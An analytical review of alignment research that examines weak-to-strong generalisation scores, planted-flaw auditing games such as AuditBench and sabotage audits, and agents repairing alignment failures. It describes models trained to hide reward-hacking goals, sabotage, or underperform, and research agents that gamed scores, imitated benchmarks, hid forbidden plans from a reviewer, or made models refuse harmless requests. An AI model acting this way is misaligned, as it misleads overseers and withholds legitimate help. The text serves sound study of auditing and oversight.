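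Unlimited submissions also made the test score a less reliable measure of performance on new questions. Researchers normally fit a model on a training set, choose between versions of it on a validation set, and use a test set once, at the end, to measure how well the chosen version does on questions it hasn't seen. The agents saw a test score after every submission and used it to choose the best version. Wen and colleagues concede that the test set was "essentially" a validation set.

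Choosing this way inflates scores even when nobody cheats. As an invented example, suppose an agent submits 100 equally good versions of a method, and luck typically moves each version's accuracy up or down by one percentage point. The highest-scoring version will land about 2.5 points above its true accuracy on average. With the 20-point gap of the earlier example, that adds about 0.13 to the PGR. Luck of this kind could easily change which method comes first, though it would not turn 0.23 into 0.97. Repeated selection over several generations could raise the PGR further.

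On maths and coding, the harder or differently sourced test questions did not expose the shortcuts, because the patterns the agents had exploited were present in those questions too. For example, if the most common answer tends to be right in one collection of maths problems, it may well tend to be right in another. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

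### Maths, coding and a production model

The team ran such a test on maths and coding, using two methods that agents had developed on chat preferences. The team could adjust numerical settings but not add or remove parts of a method. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about twice what the human-tuned methods had reached on coding. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made performance on coding worse.

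The 0.94 is the best evidence that the agents found something real. It could not have come from picking versions that happened to do well on the chat test questions, because that luck would not carry over to a different set of questions. But the test changed only the data. The teacher and student were still the same two Qwen models, and every question still had two possible answers.

The team then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using chat preference data and the infrastructure Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. The best configuration improved the held-out score by half a point, which was within the noise.

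Anthropic's two accounts differ on which method this was. In the announcement, Anthropic calls it the agents' "most effective method". In the technical report, Wen and colleagues call it "one of" the top-performing ideas and identify it as the method that estimates how reliable the teacher is on each example. That method had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat dataset, well below the record of 0.97. The technical report is probably right, since it names the method and explains how the attempt went wrong. If so, Anthropic has reported no production test of the agents' best method, and nobody has shown that method working on a large model. The failure would also be weaker evidence against the agents' best work than the announcement suggests.

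The two failures have similar explanations. The method that did badly on coding relied heavily on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code than on maths. In production, the method needed the untrained model to have clear preferences between replies, but the preferences the team extracted were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because they had the model pick A or B in a single step, without letting it reason first. That could well be true, and it would be easy to check. For now, both results suggest that methods of this kind work when the student already has good judgement and researchers know how to extract it.

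### PGR where nobody has the labels

All three scores in the PGR formula require correct labels. As Burns and colleagues note in the paper that introduced the measure, a person supervising a superhuman system on a task that no human can judge would not have these labels. So researchers can only compute PGR when weak supervision isn't strictly needed, because they could train the student on the correct labels instead.

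In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike names performance gap recovered (PGR) as the measure of progress in weak-to-strong generalisation. A critic can reply that PGR doesn't measure progress on the hard problem, which is to get trustworthy answers from a system when nobody can tell whether they are right. Calculating PGR requires correct labels, so any experiment that reports it uses questions whose answers the experimenters already have. Leike gives this objection some support by writing that, once models are superhuman, improving them will feel like optimising against a test "you can't look at and don't fully trust".

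A method could work even if missing labels made its score impossible to calculate. The more serious objection is that the methods themselves may work less well on superhuman systems, and Burns and colleagues describe two reasons to expect this. One is that much of what their student models knew was probably already in their training text. People discuss simple science and everyday ethics online, so a large model has seen good human answers to such questions. A superhuman model's knowledge of things that no person has written down may be harder to bring out.

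The other reason is that future models may find it easier to copy their supervisors' mistakes. GPT-4's training gave it little need to predict a small language model's errors, and in the experiments larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller students did. Future models that learn from human text will probably be very good at predicting what people think, including when people are mistaken. Such a model could easily give the answer that its human supervisor would have given. Its PGR would then be zero, but no one could compute it, and the supervisor would see no problem because they would agree with every answer.

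Both problems would make today's PGRs too optimistic, but experiments can reduce the uncertainty. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image-recognition system, to supervise a vision model whose initial training used no labels, and that model still did much better than AlexNet. They also proposed having children aged about eight supervise the strongest available models, to see whether human errors differ from those of small models.

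The defence of PGR is that scientists often have to trust an instrument where they cannot check it. They test a thermometer at known temperatures, such as those of melting ice and boiling water, and then use it to measure unknown ones. Similarly, if a training method recovers most of the gap in one labelled domain after another, it is reasonable to expect it to do fairly well in a domain without labels. Using a method that has never passed any test would be worse.

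This argument is sound, but it requires many domains. A method with a 63% chance of failing in a randomly chosen domain would still succeed in three out of three about 5% of the time, so a perfect record on chat, maths and coding would be compatible with a rather unreliable method. By the same 5% standard, 22 successes out of 22 would rule out failure rates above about 13%. The actual records are also imperfect. The best method in the study by Wen and colleagues recovered less than half of the gap on coding, and plain training in the study by Burns and colleagues did well on language datasets but poorly on the reward-model data.

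The calculation also assumes that the domain without labels resembles the others as much as they resemble one another, which is the weakest part of the defence. Domains usually have labels because people can easily answer the questions, or at least agree on an answer, and the domains that matter most here lack labels because people can do neither. A method that works in the labelled domains may therefore still fail badly in these, and testing it on more labelled domains would not reveal the failure.

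More successes on labelled data would add less than an understanding of when a method fails. Burns and colleagues similarly write that strong benchmark results alone won't provide the trust that high-stakes uses require. They ask whether researchers could estimate a student's error rate without any labels. One sign that needs no labels is whether the student gives compatible answers to rephrased versions of a question. Such consistency is useful evidence but not enough, since a model can be consistently wrong. EleutherAI concludes, more cautiously, that someone has to verify good generalisation against a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

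Labelled datasets could still provide a good test of such signs. A team could fix its method, predict the PGR in a new domain from evidence that requires no labels, and only then use the labels to check the prediction. If the predictions were accurate in many varied domains, including those where the method failed, a developer would have some reason to believe a prediction about a domain with no labels. The failure on coding would have been a good place to start. Wen and colleagues could explain it by the student's poor judgement of code before training, but they knew about that weakness because they had measured it against the labels.

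## Demonstrations on planted bugs and planted quirks

In a planted-flaw experiment, one group inserts a flaw into a computer program or an AI model, and another group or an AI system searches for it without knowing what it is. The flaw, such as a model's secret preference for one country's interests, can be closer to what alignment researchers fear than the questions in most labelled datasets are.

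However, the success rate in such an experiment measures how often deliberately planted flaws are found. Natural flaws may differ in how they arose, whether the searcher knows there is one to find, and whether anyone had thought of them beforehand.

### Bugs that people inserted by hand

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, in which OpenAI used tampered code to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. OpenAI asked contractors to insert bugs into ChatGPT's answers and check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This requirement made the bugs noticeably harder to find. Most of CriticGPT's training data came from this process.

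The team tested its critics on inserted bugs and on bugs ChatGPT produced itself. Contractors preferred the AI reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time on the inserted bugs. They preferred CriticGPT's reviews in 63% of comparisons on ChatGPT's own bugs.

ChatGPT's own bugs, however, were less severe on average than the inserted ones. They were also easier for people to spot, as expected, since a human rater had already noticed every bug in that set. Neither set contained natural bugs that people overlook, where an AI critic would be most useful. CriticGPT had also adapted to its training data. Before the team added a search step that produced longer reviews, the model tended to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

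McAleese and colleagues also looked for errors that nobody had noticed. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly unrelated to code, that a human had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers without critiques lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. CriticGPT probably did find real errors, but the reviewers had read its critiques first, and a persuasive critique of a good answer would also raise the 24% figure.

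A test on competition programming avoided that problem because its bugs were natural and its answer key did not depend on anyone's opinion. Contractors saw two AI-written solutions, one that passed the official tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Reviews from an early critic did not significantly help them. The team suspects they made the task unfairly hard, since they sampled many solutions to find one that passed but gave the critic only one attempt.

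When a critic complains about something other than the planted bug, a person still has to decide whether the complaint is right. The contractors agreed with one another much more about whether a review mentioned the known bug than about whether it contained nitpicks. By their ratings, CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial points far more often than human reviewers did, and people who edited its reviews fell in between. The models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, largely because a model that reports more problems is more likely to include the real ones.

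### What software engineers learned from seeded faults

Software engineers have long had a similar problem. They want to know how good a set of tests is, but usually nobody knows all the faults in a program (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*). Researchers therefore use "mutants", copies of the program with a small artificial fault. A tool might change a "less than" to a "less than or equal to". A good set of tests should catch many of the mutants.

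Just and colleagues tested whether mutants can stand in for real faults, using 357 real faults from five open-source programs totaling 321,000 lines of code. Sets of tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, and the correlation was statistically significant. It held independently of code coverage, which is how much of the program the tests run. This matters because tests that run more of a program tend to catch more faults of every kind.

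Faults that people insert by hand may be a worse substitute for real ones. Andrews (2005) concluded that automatically generated mutants resemble real faults, but that hand-seeded faults seem harder to detect than real ones. The bugs that OpenAI's contractors inserted were also harder to spot. A reviewer's score on hand-planted bugs could therefore easily underestimate its score on ordinary ones.

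A correlation like the one Just and colleagues found can justify using planted flaws to compare methods, because a reviewer that finds more planted flaws than another will probably find more natural ones too. The correlation does not show what share of the natural flaws either reviewer will find. The evidence also comes from code, where a tool can make the same mistake as a programmer. Researchers would need a collection of natural quirks to test in the same way whether the quirks they train into a model resemble those that appear by accident.

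### From human auditors to auditing agents

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published an auditing game in which the planted flaw was a language model's goal. They trained the model to pursue reward hacking, or scoring well without doing what the score was meant to measure, and to keep this objective secret. Four teams that had not been told the objective then tried to discover it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* contrasts this with a later game in which talking to the models was not enough to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming.

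Four attempts are too few to give a reliable success rate, and people cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an attempt to solve both problems by giving the job to AI agents, which can start afresh as many times as needed.

One agent investigated the model from the March game. It could chat with the model, search its training data, and use interpretability tools, which extract information from a model's internal activity. It succeeded in 13% of attempts under what Anthropic considers realistic conditions, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

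The agent's 42% win rate is closer to the human teams' result than it looks. If each team had only a 42% chance of winning, at least three of the four would still win about 20% of the time. But Anthropic used the same game while developing the agent and warns that this may make the result unrepresentative. The data search and the interpretability tools were crucial to winning. Searching the training data may lead straight to a planted objective because somebody prepared data to produce it, whereas a natural flaw may have no such data behind it.

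Two other agents had different tasks. One had to build a test for a behaviour from a description of it. In 88% of runs, its test correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and most of its failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The other agent held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying, and it found seven of ten planted quirks. A person then had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

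The 88% and the seven out of ten measure quite different abilities, because the first agent already knew what the flaw was. With only ten quirks, seven successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, even if the ten were a random sample of all quirks. One commenter on the LessWrong version of the post was more worried that the agents had missed deliberately poor research work and cheating on test cases, which the commenter thought were among the most dangerous quirks.

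### Fifty-six models with fourteen quirks

For AuditBench, a much larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 quirks. The quirks include constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

Each quirk appears in four models because the team planted it in two ways and hid it in two ways. The team trained half the models on 3,000 ordinary conversations and 3,000 in which the assistant displayed the quirk. It trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 displayed the quirk.

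Many of the models then admitted their quirk when asked, which would have made the audit very easy. The team collected these confessions, had another model rewrite them to remove the incriminating parts, and trained the quirky models on the rewritten versions. For half of the models, the team also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, which hid the quirks better.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The team told it to look for a planted behaviour and gave it ordinary chat plus at most one extra tool. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit counted as a success if another model judged at least one of them correct. The team ran 16 audits for every combination of model and tool.

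| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0 |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6 |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own. In prefilling, the auditor chooses the first words of the target's reply. A helper model wrote many different inputs for these tools and gave the auditor all the results. Petri is an automated auditing tool. Steering changes a model's internal activity while it writes.

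How the team trained a model mattered as much as the tools did. Averaged over all tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that learned their quirk from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. On models that learned from conversations and received the stronger training, the average was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The quirks and the auditor were the same in both cases, so a developer who tested an auditor only on the first kind of model would get a much more flattering result.

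Part of this difference may arise because the team refined its tools on 12 of the models, all with the weaker training against confessing. One of the 12 also appears in a case study of a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features. The model's quirk was scepticism about proposals to regulate AI, which the auditor found in only one of 16 audits with chat alone but in eight of 16 with the tool. The result would be more convincing on a model that the team had not used to develop its tools. But tuning cannot explain all the results, since text completion with a helper still succeeded 82.6% of the time on the models that had learned from documents and received the stronger training, compared with 86.6% after the weaker training.

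The audits also failed for reasons that had little to do with how well a quirk was hidden. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. The sparse autoencoder gave the auditor an excellent clue by pointing it towards the input formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the auditor mistook it for flattery. In both cases, the auditor had the evidence and misjudged what it meant. Bowkis and colleagues consider this kind of judgement hard to supervise, and researchers could detect the mistakes here only because they knew the answers.

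### Traces that training leaves behind

Planted quirks might be unusually easy to find because of the way researchers plant them. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned on a narrow range of material, such as false facts about baking cakes. They gave each fine-tuned model and its original the same random web text, recorded the internal activity of both over the first few tokens (words or pieces of words), and averaged the differences between the two.

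The difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. When the researchers amplified this difference while the model was writing, its output resembled the training material. For example, one of the cake models responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with text like a baking manual.

An auditing agent based on GPT-5 that could see these results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models when it could send them five prompts, and for 82% without sending any. An agent that could send 50 prompts but see no internal activity identified it for 39%.

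Minder and colleagues suspect that this is a form of overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so the model can improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the traces. When half the training text was unrelated, the agents could no longer reliably tell what the fine-tuning was for, although the models also learned the false facts less well. The broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left few or no detectable traces, so a flaw that emerged naturally from such training would presumably be harder to find with this method.

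AuditBench's auditor did not use this method, and its most successful tools did not look at internal activity. The traces could still affect its results, because an auditor can also recover training material by prompting. Text completion worked best on the models trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4's quirk, and Sheshadri and colleagues think this is because it matches their training format. Such a model can probably be induced to write another document of the same kind. User sampling exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers because the model invented users who claimed to work there, as in its training conversations. These are legitimate auditing methods, but a flaw that arose by accident would not come with documents that describe it.

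The audit of models trained to sabotage their developer raises a similar concern. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) found that some of their models would state their plans if the auditor started the sentence for them. The researchers warn that this technique may work only because of how they trained the models. They also intended the models to sabotage only Anthropic's work, but the behaviour spread to some unrelated coding tasks, which gave the auditor more chances to see it.

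Researchers can reply that these are faults in particular models and that they can plant quirks more carefully. AuditBench provides decent evidence for this. Tools that use internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The tools did slightly worse than ordinary chat on models with the stronger training, and they gave roughly no benefit on models that had learned from conversations and had the weaker training. Half of those conversations were unrelated to the quirk, so the result is consistent with what Minder and colleagues found about mixing in other material.

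However, this shows only that careful planting makes quirks harder to find, not that it makes them more like natural flaws. The average success rate ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on the training, and a team needs some other way to decide which figure, if either, predicts performance on a natural flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which of their training methods produces models most like future ones. They add that all 56 models are narrow fine-tunes, which may make them easier to audit than models in which a problem developed more diffusely.

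One compromise is to plant the cause of a flaw and let the flaw develop by itself. Six of the models that Minder and colleagues studied were trained this way. Their training data contained only bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, but they became misaligned more generally. The training was still narrow enough to leave traces. A more realistic version would use the broad mixture of tasks that developers use for commercial models, but researchers would have less control over which flaw appeared.

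### Knowing that there is something to find

All 56 AuditBench models have a quirk, and the auditor knows that each one does. It can therefore keep searching until it finds something strange, and it isn't penalized for making nine wrong guesses alongside a right one. In a real audit, nobody can tell the auditor in advance whether the model has a problem, because that is what the developer wants to find out.

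The reliability of an alarm depends heavily on how many of the audited models are flawed. An auditor might raise the alarm on 60% of flawed models and 30% of sound ones. In a test where every model is flawed, it scores 60% and raises no false alarms, because there are no sound models to flag. Among 1,000 models, of which 50 are flawed, it would raise 30 correct alarms and 285 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be right. A clean report would lower the chance that a model is flawed only from 5% to about 3%.

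Treutlein and colleagues came closer to a real audit by including models with nothing planted in them. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide this from auditors. They also included two versions without the sabotage training. An automated agent then generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who plays the same role in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to decide which models had been trained to sabotage.

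The researcher classified all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the others. Coin tosses would get all five right about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation, especially as he found clear examples of sabotage. But an estimate of just under 50% leaves a lot of doubt about whether a model is harmless, and he had seen warning signs in the harmless models that would have needed more work in a real audit.

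The agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It usually noticed sabotage when summarising a single conversation, but the sabotage didn't stand out in its overall report or average scores because all five models often misbehaved in other ways. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues say that the agent would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the ordinary commercial model, which misbehaves less. They also expect a saboteur whose bad work looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to identify, since an auditor might have to examine its average performance over many tasks.

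### Flaws that nobody thought to plant

Experimenters can only plant flaws that somebody has thought of. In AuditBench, each flaw must also be simple enough to describe in a sentence or two, so that another model can recognise a correct guess. Planted quirks may therefore favour auditors who share the experimenters' ideas about what could go wrong.

The results with Petri show how much an auditor's starting ideas affect what it finds. Sheshadri and colleagues used Petri's standard set of 106 starting scenarios, many of which give a model an opportunity for serious sabotage. They had not tailored the scenarios to the 14 quirks. One quirk makes a model withhold information from users who might harm animals. The auditor found it in 60 of 64 audits with ordinary chat, but in only 37 with Petri's summaries, which led it to spend much of its effort on other ideas, such as whether the model wanted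 to preserve itself. Petri did help with a quirk that made models agree with mistaken users, which the auditor found in 41 of 64 audits instead of 17. Researchers had already imagined both quirks, and an auditor's blind spots could do more harm when nobody has imagined the flaw.

In planted-flaw experiments, finding a natural flaw can even count as a failure. Llama 3.3 had quirks of its own before it was trained to be PRISM-4, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove them. An auditor that accurately reported one of these but missed the planted quirk would fail. In a similar case from the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, one of the supposedly harmless models gave a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. The auditor treated this as a warning sign of sabotage but could not confirm any other clear examples. The report was a false lead in the game, but it was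 also an unplanted problem in a model that Anthropic had built for internal use.

Auditing agents have also found unplanted problems in commercial models. Anthropic reports that its agent for exploratory conversations found behaviours described in the published safety assessment of Claude 4, including a "spiritual bliss" state that long conversations tended to drift into. In mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their alignment tests on each other's public models. Anthropic says that its auditing agents helped find reward hacking and whistleblowing, in which a model reports its users' apparent wrongdoing to others. In 2026, Anthropic used Petri to explore simulated workplaces and again found harmful behaviour that nobody had planted. Researchers supplied the initial ideas by thinking of situations in which an agent's failure would plausibly do harm, and the automated runs were followed by manual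 work.

These cases are good evidence that the agents can find behaviors that developers did not plant. A person can confirm such a discovery without an answer key for the whole model by reading the conversation, checking that the model did what the agent reported, and rerunning the scenario to see whether the behavior happens regularly. It is harder to confirm why the model did it, or whether it would do the same outside a simulation. People also cannot tell from confirmed discoveries how many natural flaws the agents missed, so they cannot calculate a success rate comparable with seven out of ten.

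A developer could get closer to such a rate by using flaws that users discover after a model's release. It could keep a copy of each released model and, once users find flaws, ask auditing agents that have never read about those flaws to examine the copy. Just and colleagues used real faults similarly. The flaws would be natural and discovered without the agents' help, but the collection would contain only flaws that somebody had noticed, as with the bugs that OpenAI took from ChatGPT's answers. To keep the test fair, the developer would also have to include models with no known flaw and record every alarm the agents raised about them.

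## Demonstrations scored on safety benchmarks and automated audits

After an auditor finds a flaw in a model, the developer still has to remove it without causing new ones. Some demonstrations give this work to AI agents and score the repaired model on safety benchmarks. For example, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes models with little human help. The agent reduced the models' failure rates on problems such as sycophancy and political bias.

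A more extensive test followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten alignment failures, partly because public benchmarks for them already existed, and had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on the failures.

### How the agents looked for a fix

The agents worked on one failure at a time, each in an open model with two to seven billion parameters. The model for deception was Gemma-2-2B. One agent's write-up gives the example of a small model that correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, but continues a passage that says the capital is Sydney as if that were true. For each failure, the team picked a model with a lot of room to improve. This is realistic, since developers also repair models that misbehave, but gains could be much smaller on a model that already behaves fairly well.

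Four Claude agents first surveyed the research literature. Five others then searched for a fix in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing a forum and a leaderboard. In each round, an agent chose an idea and wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any results. Monitoring agents checked that the code matched the paper and followed the rules, which banned benchmark data and any training answers written by the agent or by a larger model. The target model was then trained with the method for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program returned the scores.

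The agents knew which benchmarks they were trying to improve scores on but never saw the test questions. They also submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions. This made it much harder to work out individual answers from changes in the score, which the agents in the April study had done.

Most of the methods trained the target model on its own better answers. The winning method for reducing deception used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a true statement or a false one. It trained the model to continue from the true statement and correct the false one. If the prompts had contained only false statements, the model might have learned to contradict everything.

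### Why a method had to improve every benchmark

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covered on each one:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.8 has closed 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% of the gap. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these figures, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product.

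Under a geometric mean, an agent can't score well if it ignores a benchmark it finds difficult. Suppose one method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third, while another closes 50% on all three. The first method has the higher ordinary average, 60% to 50%, but its geometric mean is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0, which is zero, while the second method's is 50%. Even if the first method closed 10% of the gap on the third benchmark, its geometric mean would be only 43%.

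The team also kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. Each hidden benchmark had to test the same kind of failure with different material, but some differed much more than others. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing, the hidden benchmark used a new setting in which the model uses software tools. For power seeking, it used new text-adventure games from a benchmark the agents were already optimising.

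The last test was Petri. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a scenario meant to provoke the failure and talked to the model for one, three or five turns. A second copy of Claude then rated the model's worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10.

### Gains on the hidden benchmarks and in Petri

The table gives the winning method's geometric mean for each failure on the benchmarks that the agents were optimising.

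| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed (%) | Hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | 96 | Text-adventure games |
| Deception | Says what it believes is false, under pressure | 82 | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79 | Tasks with software tools |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67 | A new family of disguises |
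| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60 | Two-person stories, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information | 57 | Cases under another privacy law |
| Power seeking | Does harm to gain a needless advantage | 41 | New games, same benchmark |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40 | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | Sounds confident when it does not know | 39 | Science questions |
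| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26 | False premises, repeated pushback |

For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. If the methods had no effect on that benchmark and each comparison were a coin toss, this would happen about once in a thousand tries. The gains are therefore very probably real, though this count doesn't measure their size.

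The team chose each method for further testing by picking the one with the best hidden score from the leading candidates. This selection slightly inflates the hidden scores, but the team had not used Petri to select anything. In Petri, the selected methods did better than the original models for almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, the biggest of which had 14 billion parameters.

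The Petri results are less uniform than the benchmark scores. On prompt injection, the winning method lowered the Petri score from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way to the best possible score of 1 and similar to the 79% of the gap it closed on the benchmarks. On deception, it lowered the Petri score from 7.5 to 5.7, only 28% of the way, although it closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. The scales aren't strictly comparable, since Petri's judge rates the worst moment of each conversation. But someone who saw only the 82% would probably expect a much more honest model than the Petri score indicates.

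The benchmarks were also poor at ranking the better methods. On deception, a mid-ranked method did about as well in Petri as the winner. On prompt injection, a mid-ranked method improved by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the benchmarks could offer little further guidance, the small models could not get much safer, or the gains were continuing too slowly to detect with so few methods.

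Two extra runs restricted the agents to ideas that an AI judge considered surprising, and gave similar results. On sycophancy, the restricted agents closed 34% of the benchmark gap, compared with 23% for the ordinary agents after a similar number of attempts, but in Petri their method was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training. On power seeking, the two methods tied on the benchmarks, but the restricted agents' method was far safer in Petri. A developer choosing by benchmark score would have picked the method that did worse in Petri for sycophancy, and would have had no reason to prefer the one that did better there for power seeking.

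### The comparison with human researchers

The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents worked in parallel, so this took about 32 agent-hours, not counting the literature survey.

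The people had to submit a written plan, which the team carried out for them. They never saw a score and could not revise their plans, while the agents made roughly 150 attempts and saw the result of each. This difference is especially important because the score is a geometric mean, so a plan that improves two benchmarks but leaves a third unchanged scores zero, and its author has no chance to fix it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

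The agents' figure is also the highest of about 150 noisy scores, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues point this out and say they don't regard the result as a direct comparison. They see it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents try many methods, and people refine the promising ones.

*Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the study, reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception on average, while people closed 20%. The 85% averages the best method from each of several runs, but the 20% averages all six human ideas. Anthropic also reports a much smaller lead for the agents' best method, which did 20% better than the best human idea. Both of those methods worked mainly by training the model to give the same honest answer with and without pressure.

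The agents' advantage seems to come largely from trying ideas and measuring the results. On jailbreaks, five agents needed 14.5 hours to overtake the best of seven human ideas, although on reward hacking they were ahead from the start. A fairer comparison would give human researchers the same leaderboard and the same number of attempts.

Starting from a human idea didn't improve the agents' scores, which were similar in 30 runs with such an idea and 30 without. When five agents working on jailbreaks each started from a different human idea, they still converged on similar methods, and most of the extra variety had disappeared after about 20 attempts. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. This may be true of choosing a method, but people had already chosen the failures, the benchmarks and the rules.

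### What the capability check missed

A model can become safer by becoming less useful, so the team tested every method on general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. They rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's on at least one of the three tests. Each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so the intervals are wide, and drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points go undetected. For example, a model that went from following 70% of instructions to 60% could still pass.

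The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one drop could be chance, but ten out of ten are much harder to attribute to chance, just as ten gains out of ten on the hidden benchmarks are convincing. Some of the failures share an original model, however, so the results are not fully independent. The method that closed 96% of the gap on reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points.

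In some cases, this may be a direct side effect of the repair. If a model learns to ignore suspicious additions to a prompt, it may also ignore harmless ones, such as a request for a particular format. The agent that won on deception added examples to prevent this, but instruction-following still fell by about 10 points. Chen and colleagues write that the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged. Retesting only the ten winners, with several thousand questions each, would measure any change much more precisely and take little extra compute.

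### Tuning on a single benchmark

To test whether using several benchmarks mattered, the team had one group of agents work on prompt injection with only one benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of the two other benchmarks that the full experiment would have used, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 11.9%.

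But a chart in the paper also shows that the method closed 69.4% of the gap on the hidden benchmark with software tools, a result the accompanying discussion doesn't mention. So the method carried over to one of the three benchmarks that the agents had not optimised for, the one that looked most different. The experiment shows that success on one benchmark can carry over to others, but doesn't do so reliably.

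The team repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three groups of eight agents, each optimising a different benchmark. Every group improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on the other tests was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. This average is a little hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues included in it a test of whether the model still answers harmless requests.

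The groups also found that they could easily score well by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. On one benchmark, the methods that the team rejected for causing too many refusals closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those it accepted. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests. A model that refuses everything would score very well on a jailbreak benchmark that contains only harmful requests.

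Chen and colleagues recommend using as many benchmarks as possible. This makes shortcuts harder only if the benchmarks have different weaknesses, and people have to judge in advance whether they do.

### Thirty-nine flagged methods

After the runs, an AI monitor read the agents' transcripts, including their private reasoning, and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one of these behaviors. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky rerun, and none became a reported result.

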